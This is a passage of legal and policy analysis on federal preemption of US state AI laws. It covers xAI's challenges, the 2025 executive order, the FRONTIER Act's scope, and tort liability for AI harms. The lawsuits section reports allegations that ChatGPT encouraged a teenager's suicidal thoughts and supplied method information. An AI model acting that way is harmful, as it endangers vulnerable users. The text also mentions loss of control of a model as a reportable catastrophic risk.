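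xAI's Colorado case ended up testing very little. The company sued in April 2026 over the 2024 discrimination act, arguing among other things that the act's public summaries and reports to the Attorney General would force it to adopt the state's views on discrimination. The Justice Department joined with a different argument, based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act exempted systems used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. This was the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law, according to LexisNexis (2026). The court paused enforcement, and legislators replaced the act before any ruling.

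The suit could still resume. The April order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also refers to legislation that might replace the original act, and the new act's rules are not yet final. The new act is weaker, so xAI and the Justice Department would have less to challenge.

| State law | Challenger | Main claim | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839: election deepfakes | Kohls and others | Free speech | Judge blocked it in August 2025 |
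| California AB 2655: removal by platforms | Kohls and others | Conflict with Section 230 | State appealed; both sides filed briefs by March 2026 |
| California AB 2013: training data summaries | xAI | Compelled speech | Appeal pending on November 28, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205: discrimination | xAI, Justice Department | Compelled speech, equal protection | Court paused the case; state repealed the act in May 2026 |
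| Minnesota HF 1606: "nudification" tools | xAI | Free speech | xAI appealed in September 2026 |

None of these laws is a frontier safety law, but a broad ruling for xAI in its challenge to AB 2013 could undermine the transparency duties in the frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose but that the consequences would be very serious if it won.

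Parts of the frontier acts may be harder to defend than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, and the Ninth Circuit has been wary of laws that require judgments about harm. It blocked one California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. In November 2026, it allowed California to require companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A model's release date and supported languages resemble the emissions figures, but a summary of catastrophic risk is more like the blocked reports because the developer has to decide what counts as dangerous and how likely it is.

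Frontier disclosures are also less clearly commercial speech. Few customers choose a chatbot based on how its developer would respond to the theft of model weights, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. California's interest in preventing mass casualties would then be much more compelling than an interest in satisfying consumers' curiosity. The state could also argue that SB 53 doesn't make companies repeat its opinions, because each company sets its own thresholds and describes its own methods.

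The notices that Colorado employers must send are probably the safest disclosures in either class. Each goes to one person, describes one transaction, and mostly states facts about how a tool contributed to it. Disclosures that a chatbot is not human are similarly safe.

### The December 2025 executive order

Trump's order has been the basis for most federal action against state AI laws. It told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, a description aimed at Colorado. It also had to include laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosures, which could equally cover SB 53 and AB 2013.

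The order could not repeal any of these laws. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and agency rules made under those acts. The president can use an executive order to direct how federal officials use powers they already have. Trump can have government lawyers sue Colorado, but only a judge can block Colorado's statute, and only on a legal ground that would exist without the order. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

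The order also asked the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a company would be deceiving whoever relies on its score if a state law pressured it to adjust an accurate score to avoid discrimination. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that used Colorado's 2024 act as its example. Colorado had repealed that act seven weeks earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A policy statement sets out an agency's reading of the law but does not bind courts, and EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

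That theory hardly applies to frontier laws, which don't dictate a model's answers. For disclosure laws, the order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission would need authority from Congress to impose such a standard, and Congress created it to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, not AI laboratories.

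Withholding federal money may be more effective against state AI laws than any of these legal theories. States with laws on the Commerce list would lose access to the part of a federal broadband programme not meant for building networks. The order also required other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. A state that accepted would keep its statute on the books, but companies could ignore it for several years. Congress controls federal spending, however, so agencies can impose only the conditions that its statutes allow. The order reflects this limit by applying the broadband penalty "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

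The order's protection for child safety laws applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers would recommend to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the administration intervened in frontier AI more forcefully than any state had. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because it was concerned about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock explains that in practice the company had to withdraw the model from everyone, since a public service can't easily tell which users are foreign nationals. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew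 its two most advanced models and restored them on July 1.

In the Fable 5 case, the administration relied on powers Congress had granted. Export control law can treat sharing sensitive technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Bullock considers this use of the law legally questionable, because Congress did not write it with frontier models in mind and Anthropic got no due process.

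The episode supports Bullock's argument about capacity. Federal officials were apparently surprised by what the model could do and had to improvise with a tool designed for something else. But the episode also weakens the claim that federal control would give developers one clear set of rules. SB 53 specifies in advance what a company must publish and when it must report, and none of the three state acts lets officials stop a release. In June the federal government stopped one without a published safety standard. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has since sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

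The export controls did not displace any state law. Anthropic still had to give California its framework and incident reports while its models were offline, and a developer could in future face both a federal order to withdraw a model and a state penalty for how it handled the same risk. Export controls also do little about consumer harms. They can keep a model from foreign users, but they were not designed to address a biased hiring tool that an American company sells to American employers.

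## How preemption clauses divide state AI laws

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a bill preempting state AI laws, but its members and the White House had proposed several ways to do it. The proposals divide state laws by whether they single out AI, by whether they regulate the development or the use of a model, or by the subject of the duty they impose. Depending on which division Congress adopts, states might lose only frontier laws like SB 53, or also rules on training data, hiring software and chatbots.

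### Barring laws that single out AI

The House moratorium of 2025 used the simplest test, which was whether a law singled out AI. It would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, while leaving generally applicable laws in force. States could not have enforced a frontier law like SB 53 or a hiring law like Colorado's. According to Bullock, the moratorium would have put "essentially nothing" in their place.

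Under this test, whether a law survives preemption depends largely on how legislators phrase it. Suppose Colorado required employers to explain every rejection, whether a manager or a program made the decision. That law would survive because it is general, even though it would burden far more businesses than SB 26-189 does. A general rule may be better for intimate images anyway, since the federal removal duty already covers both real photographs and fakes. But California couldn't easily rewrite SB 53 as a general law, because only AI developers use 10^26 operations to train a model.

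In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework, a set of recommendations that would also leave general laws alone. Under the framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose an "undue burden," a term that leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. A judge might have to decide whether Colorado's 30-day explanations burden employers more than they help applicants. In *Ross*, the pork case, some Supreme Court justices thought judges had no way to make such comparisons. A small vendor like Tally, the hiring software company with 12 employees, could not know in advance which state rules a court would uphold.

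### Barring laws on model development

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would create federal duties for frontier developers. It would also preempt certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that period, no state could establish, continue or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

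The draft defines a model narrowly, as the weights a developer produces by training. Development means what the developer does to the model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the thresholds for release. Deployment means making the model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software. States could still regulate what happens at or after deployment, including products built from the model. The draft would also leave in place common law claims and general laws on subjects such as civil rights and privacy.

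In the hiring example, Northgate's training of its general-purpose model counts as development, so Colorado could not regulate that work specifically. Renting the model to Tally counts as deployment. Colorado could regulate Tally, which builds a product on the model, and Juniper, which uses that product to screen drivers, even though the state's own statute calls Tally a "developer".

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the state laws at stake. The draft would "federalize" the frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national duties that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also preempt two California consumer laws, AB 2013 on training data and part of SB 942 on marking AI-generated media. Federal law would not replace either with an equivalent duty, because transparency reporting would apply only at the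 frontier and a federal standards agency would write only voluntary standards for marking media. A company like Harrow, which fine-tuned Northgate's model, would no longer have to publish a summary of its training data.

The sponsors' list therefore shows that the draft would reach beyond catastrophic risk, though lawyers disagree about how far. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the preemption "important but limited". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could preempt several state laws on developers, including the three frontier acts.

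### Bullock and Chilson on the word "model"

In the most detailed argument about the June draft, Charlie Bullock calls its preemption "sweeping" and the policy analyst Neil Chilson calls it "extremely narrow". They disagree about whether courts would look at a state law's wording or its practical effect, and about what counts as regulating a model.

Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Some statutes preempt state laws "relating to" a subject, which can cover any law with a connection to it. The federal law on junk email preempts only laws that "expressly" regulate its subject, so a court can decide whether a state law is preempted by reading its text. Bullock places the June draft between the two and expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice.

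His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California instead banned the sale of meat from pigs whose treatment it considered inhumane. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the ban had stood, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by calling its rule a ban on selling meat. California won in *Ross* because the producers relied on the Commerce Clause instead of a federal preemption clause.

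By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the June draft by banning the sale of models trained without a safety test. Bullock goes further and expects courts to preempt any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI. He concludes that courts would almost certainly preempt AB 2013, Colorado's SB 26-189, Texas's TRAIGA and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, and that they might preempt chatbot laws like Idaho's.

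Chilson replies in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft refers to the development of an AI *model*. Only a few companies train cutting-edge models, while businesses and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands, and probably millions, of AI applications a year. State laws that regulate "developers" usually mean the people who build applications. Under the June draft, those people work with a model that someone has already deployed. Chilson adds that even if courts do consider a law's effects, only its effect on model development matters, and few state laws affect model development.

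Chilson is more convincing about Colorado. SB 26-189 mainly regulates companies like Tally and Juniper, neither of which trains a model. Chilson acknowledges that some duties on makers of components might apply to a model developer. But even if Northgate contracted to supply a model for ranking applicants, it would have to provide documentation because it supplied the model, and the draft treats supply as deployment. The draft therefore seems unlikely to preempt the whole Colorado act.

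The Texas law, TRAIGA, is a closer case. It forbids developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. Fine-tuning a model for that purpose is developing a model by any definition. Chilson points out that Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. A court might split the statute and let Texas penalize distributing such a system but not training it.

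The disagreement about Idaho is partly technical. Its chatbot law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with a child. Bullock thinks operators might realistically manage this only through training or fine-tuning. Chilson lists other methods, such as written instructions to the model, filters on its output, and human review. Many operators rent their models and cannot retrain them, yet the law applies to them too, and it exempts developers from liability for third-party operators' violations. Idaho's law therefore seems to regulate developers less directly than California's meat ban regulated slaughterhouses. Bullock's case would be stronger if filters did not work. A court might then need expert evidence about chatbots to decide whether federal law preempted the statute, and the answer could change as the technology changed.

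Bullock has good precedents for judging a state law by its effect rather than its wording, but the draft gives some support to a narrower test. Its findings and a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte both refer to state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests a law's aim. The operative clause instead uses "regulating", which could include a law's effect, and courts normally give that clause more weight than the findings.

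Despite their different labels, the two writers partly agree. Chilson accepts that the three frontier acts, the part of AB 2013 that requires documentation of training data, and a California privacy rule on training decision-making software arguably regulate model development. So even on the narrow reading, the draft would preempt some consumer rules.

Bullock's most important objection concerns laws that states have not yet passed. Suppose that in 2028 a state wanted to require developers to test every new model, before release, for whether it encourages self-harm. The June draft would bar this consumer rule, however a court read the word "model", because it regulates how a developer evaluates a model before deployment. The draft has no child safety rules to replace it.

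### The FRONTIER Act's scope

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. The bill preempts state laws based on the subject of the duties they impose, so which laws it preempts depends on how it defines catastrophic risk.

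The definition closely follows SB 53's. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Both definitions include autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, as well as escape from human control, and both make the same exceptions. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. It counts help that is not publicly available, whereas SB 53 requires the help to be expert-level. The June draft had no single-incident requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum observed, so the July bill moved closer to the state acts. A model that defrauded three million people of $400 each might again fall outside the definition.

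The bill's duties increase with a company's size, measured as its and its affiliates' combined revenue and AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report at release; report critical safety incidents |
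| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

Every tier requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kestrel, the start-up that spent $150 million on one training run, would be in the lowest tier. The June draft would have excluded the company. Northgate's $8 billion in revenue is enough for the top tier, so its tier would depend on its spending. The federal tests would reflect changes sooner than the state ones, because companies would apply them on the first day of each month instead of once a calendar year.

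The bill also covers some incidents that state laws do not. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

A weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The department is supposed to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training methods. But more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

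### What section 9 preempts

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The section expressly preserves general laws, most rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI. The exception for rules on deployers does not cover duties a state imposes on developers about the training, evaluation or release of models.

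The word "new" makes it uncertain whether section 9 would displace SB 53. California could argue that SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026 and that the section stops only later additions. A court might read "new" as covering any duty that federal law does not already impose, which would leave states free to enforce identical rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to displace all three. Congress could remove the ambiguity by deleting the word or adding a date.

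Even if section 9 reaches existing laws, parts of them would probably survive. The bans in California and Illinois on retaliating against safety staff are not rules about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Their survival would matter because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the omission odd, since an employee could be fired for reporting an incident to the new federal office. It also questions whether it is wise to displace state laws when the federal version "might not survive review". If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties but left section 9 in force, companies might owe neither federal nor state disclosures.

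Section 9 may also leave room for much stricter state laws. A release ban like the one in SB 1047 requires no disclosure, audit or report, so it does not fit any of the three subjects. Section 9 would stop a state from requiring outside certification before release, but its text does not clearly stop a state from banning the release. Oddly, states would lose the mild duties they have enacted but might keep the power to impose the kind of ban Newsom vetoed. A court could still find that such a ban conflicted with the rest of the federal act, particularly the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers.

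Other federal proposals would close that gap. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn summarizes a bill that would preempt state regulation of frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk". That language plainly covers a state ban on releasing a model. The June draft would also block such a ban, because it counts the decision to release a model as development. A Senate draft that Stan reported in September would both create a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

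Section 9 also protects every AI developer from state disclosure duties about catastrophic risk, although only large developers would have to publish a federal framework. New York could not require a framework from Kestrel, even though the federal duty would not apply to it. States could probably still regulate a model that only designs proteins, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from general-purpose frontier models.

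### Federal rules as a floor

In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that makes the federal rules a floor. A state could then keep its frontier rules and its consumer rules and add to either, which removes most of the difficulty of sorting state laws. For example, State Senator Andrew Gounardes has proposed adding third-party verification to New York's RAISE Act. Section 9 of the July bill would probably block this as a new duty about outside verification, but under a floor New York could require verification even from developers too small for the top federal tier.

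Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took the same approach on November 19 in their outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The members were still seeking comments on the bill's text.

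Under a federal floor, developers may have to satisfy several regulators at once. Northgate could need a federal audit and an Illinois audit of the same framework, though one auditor might do both. Courts would normally still displace a state rule if a company could not obey both it and the federal rule, for example if a state ordered the company to publish a document that federal law required it to keep secret.

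### Six state laws under five designs

The table applies each design to six state laws. "Disputed" means that Bullock and Chilson disagree, and "unclear" means that the wording leaves the question open. The entries for the White House framework assume that Congress enacted the framework's recommendations.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | November revision |
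|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: catastrophic risk | Barred | Probably barred | Barred | Probably barred, except whistleblower rules | Survives |
| Colorado SB 26-189: automated decisions | Barred | Unclear | Disputed; most of it probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| California AB 2013: training data | Barred | Probably barred | Barred | Survives | Survives |
| Texas TRAIGA: harmful intent | Barred | Unclear | Disputed; may survive in part | Survives | Survives |
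| Idaho SB 1297: chatbots | Barred | Unclear | Disputed; probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Texas sexual deepfake law | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The deepfake law is a difficult case for the moratorium because people can make fake sexual videos with ordinary editing software as well as with AI. A statute looks general if it punishes both, but not if it is limited to AI output. This question doesn't arise under the June draft, because the offence is producing or distributing a video rather than training a model.

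The White House framework produces the most uncertainty. It treats AI development as a national matter, which suggests it would bar SB 53 and AB 2013. Whether it would also bar the Colorado, Texas and Idaho laws would depend on what counts as an undue burden. Idaho could argue that its statute protects children, a traditional state function, but the statute applies only to conversational AI and so is not a general law.

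The June draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most clearly in how they treat AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about how they trained a model. Chilson and Bullock both expect the June draft to preempt that requirement. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preempts training disclosure rules only where the disclosures relate to catastrophic risks. A list of copyrighted books in the training data doesn't relate to those risks, so California could keep requiring it.

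### Which dividing line fits the two classes

A test based on whether a law singles out AI does not separate frontier safety rules from consumer harm rules, because both consist largely of AI-specific statutes. The moratorium would therefore have removed nearly everything in the table. A negligence suit against a frontier developer, even one over a catastrophe, would survive because negligence law is general. The test suits someone who objects to AI legislation as such, but it is of little use to someone who wants Congress to handle frontier safety and the states to handle consumer harm.

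Dividing development from use works better, because the frontier acts regulate the companies that train models and most consumer laws regulate what people do with them. But this division puts some consumer rules on the federal side, including AB 2013 and any future duty to test models for harm to children. It can also put frontier rules on the state side. Suppose a developer loses control of a model six months after releasing it, and someone is injured as a result. SB 53 requires an incident report, and the June draft's savings clause preserves state laws on activities after deployment. Trahan's office clearly meant to replace all of SB 53, but the clause, read literally, might leave part of its incident reporting in place.

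Sorting laws by the subject of the duty fits the two classes best. Of the six laws in the table, section 9 could preempt only SB 53, whether the relevant conduct took place before or after release. Sorting this way also means judges don't have to decide whether an operator can control a chatbot with filters or has to retrain it.

This line also has weak points, the most serious of which is section 9's definition of incident reporting. The definition covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the "material failure of a safety mitigation", without saying that the incident must be catastrophic. If a state required developers to report cases in which a chatbot's safeguards failed and an adult user harmed himself, a developer could argue that section 9 bars the rule, and the exception for laws protecting minors would not help. The heading "Frontier AI incident reporting"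 supports a narrower reading, but adding "catastrophic" to the definition would be safer.

States could also try to work around a numerical definition. A legislature might require developers to publish plans for incidents that kill more than ten people, and argue that the rule is not about catastrophic risk because the definition starts above 50 deaths. Those plans would also have to cover an incident that killed 500, so a court that followed *Harris* would probably treat the rule as a catastrophic risk disclosure. A rule limited to incidents that kill 11 to 50 people would have a better chance of avoiding preemption, but few legislators would want safety plans that left out deadlier incidents.

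Dividing laws by subject also does not settle whether Congress should set a ceiling on state rules. Congress could use section 9's three subjects, with a tighter definition of incidents, to decide which duties become national and still let states add to them. If it preferred a ceiling, it could preempt state rules only for developers that owe the matching federal duty. New York could then require a framework from Kestrel but not from Northgate, and no company would be exempt from state rules merely because it was too small for the federal rules to cover.

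## Liability for catastrophes and for consumer harms

Most of the federal proposals would preserve general tort law, which lets people sue over careless conduct and defective products. Victims could still sue an AI company even if Congress took over regulating frontier safety. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but a much stronger one for some harms than for others.

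### When liability works better than regulation

A government can make companies pay after an accident, or it can tell them in advance which precautions to take. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the standard economic comparison of the two, argues that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

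Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, so it works well when they understand the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any state agency does, but their knowledge has limits. Anthropic's audits, for example, gave no warning of the 2026 break-ins. Hiring software is easier for outsiders to understand because a regulator can submit matched résumés and count the results. If knowledge were the only consideration, liability would suit catastrophes better than biased hiring.

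Running costs also favor liability for catastrophes and rules for consumer harms. Courts spend money only after someone is hurt, while frontier developers must write frameworks and pay auditors every year, even if no disaster happens. Consumer harms can produce thousands of small claims, and a lawyer may cost more than the victim lost. A simple rule, such as the 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, is cheaper than a separate lawsuit over each image.

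A company may avoid liability if victims don't know what harmed them or can't prove it. A rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software scored her, and the maker of a deepfake may be anonymous. The family of a teenager who confided in a chatbot can at least look for the conversations. After a biological attack, investigators would work hard to find the cause, but they might never learn how much a model had helped if the attacker ran it on his own computer and destroyed the records.

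Three of the four factors therefore give only mixed support for regulating frontier developers in advance. The case for doing so depends heavily on the fourth, the risk that a developer couldn't pay for the harm it caused.

Governments can also use liability and regulation together. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that neither reduces risk enough by itself, because regulators know too little and companies discount the harm they won't have to pay for. Using both is generally better, so adopting safety frameworks doesn't give a legislature a reason to abolish lawsuits.

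### A harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But a court can't collect more than the developer's $5 billion, so the developer's expected liability is only $5 million.

Now suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million and halve the risk. It would save society $50 million on average but save the developer only $2.5 million. A developer that cared only about its own money would not buy it.

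In general, a company's expected liability is the chance of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. The table keeps the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the assets at $5 billion.

| Size of the harm | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
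| $100 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million |

This developer could pay for an incident that barely met SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Its liability stops growing at $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion.

The calculation may exaggerate the problem for the largest laboratories, because their shareholders could also lose the market value of the business, which may be far greater than the assets in its accounts. The problem is worst for a company like Kestrel, the start-up whose low revenue exempts it from the main duties and penalties in the state frontier acts. On this reasoning, the acts exempt the companies that most need regulation, since lawsuits do least to restrain a company with little to lose.

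### Proposals for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made several of the best-known proposals on liability for AI catastrophes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil would instead apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced models, as courts already do with abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Even a careful developer would then have to pay for harm its model caused.

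Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means when nobody fully understands how to make a model safe. One objection is that courts rarely call an activity abnormally dangerous if it is in common use, as chatbots now are. Another is that a developer can't charge for all the benefits of its model, particularly if it gives the model away, so making it pay for all the harms could discourage useful releases. Strict liability also makes cases easier to win but doesn't increase the amount a company can pay.

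Weil would address that last problem by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. In the example above, the developer couldn't pay for $95 billion of the possible harm, so it can ignore $95 million in expected cost. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident with $10 million in damage. A court could make the developer take that $95 million into account by adding $950 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

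An award that large would be hard to defend on appeal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional, and this one would be 95 times the damages. Judges may sometimes consider the harm that conduct could have caused, but then a jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The right award would be $9.5 million if the true chance were 1 in 100,000, and $9.5 billion, more than the company has, if it were 1 in 100.

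The method also fails if no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 suggest that some risks cause smaller incidents first, but a biological attack might come without warning.

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. If the developer in the example had to buy $10 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $15 billion. The insurer would need to charge at least $10 million for the risk, and it might charge less to a company with better safeguards. An insurer could do some of a regulator's work, because it would lose its own money if it accepted a poor safety plan.

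Insurers would find it hard to set a premium for catastrophe cover. If a $10 billion loss came once every ten years, they would need at least $1 billion a year, but if it came once every 1,000 years, $10 million a year would be enough. Four years without a catastrophe can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Insurers might refuse to offer the cover, and a compulsory insurance law would then amount to a ban on frontier development.

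Safe harbours would reduce developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that private bodies overseen by government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would similarly have made certification a defence in some injury and property damage suits.

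A safe harbour gives companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny and helps a careful developer predict its costs. But a developer that has been certified has less reason to fix a danger the certifier missed. This matters a great deal for frontier models because the developer often knows more than the certifier. Colorado's repealed act offered weaker protection, a presumption of reasonable care that the Attorney General could rebut. A similar presumption in tort suits would reward developers for being audited without protecting a developer that hid what it knew.

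### The chatbot death cases

Courts have far more experience with consumer harms than with catastrophes. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that the product liability claims could proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

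The case settled before a verdict. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The settlements covered five families' suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the terms are confidential, according to Wisner Baum, a plaintiffs' law firm. Confidential settlements may compensate families quickly, but they leave other companies unsure what the law requires and how much a breach would cost.

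Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

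Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that same week. Many of the allegations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over its social media services.

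Much of the argument in these cases is about whether a chatbot is a product. The law usually imposes strict liability for defects in products but not for poor services. According to Just Security, AI companies argue that chatbots are services and that the companies owe no duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. Congress could settle the product question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products.

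Causation is harder to resolve by statute. A jury has to decide whether a teenager would have died without the chatbot. Transcripts help the jury because they record what he wrote and how the chatbot answered. They may also support the company's defense, for instance if the chatbot repeatedly gave him a crisis line number.

The same disputes would arise after a catastrophe. If someone used a model to plan an attack, the victims' lawyers would have to show that the developer owed a duty to strangers and that the model's help made a difference. They might also argue that the model was a defective product. Judges would look for precedents in the chatbot cases, so consumer litigation is already shaping the law of catastrophic harm. This is a good reason not to write two entirely separate liability codes.

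### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, tests whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the final decisions. Mobley alleges that Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, so he argues that it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court let the claims proceed, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

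In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

More than 15,000 people have joined a group suing Workday over AI hiring. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the group and to refuse permission for larger classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. Lin will hear both requests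 on March 9, 2027.

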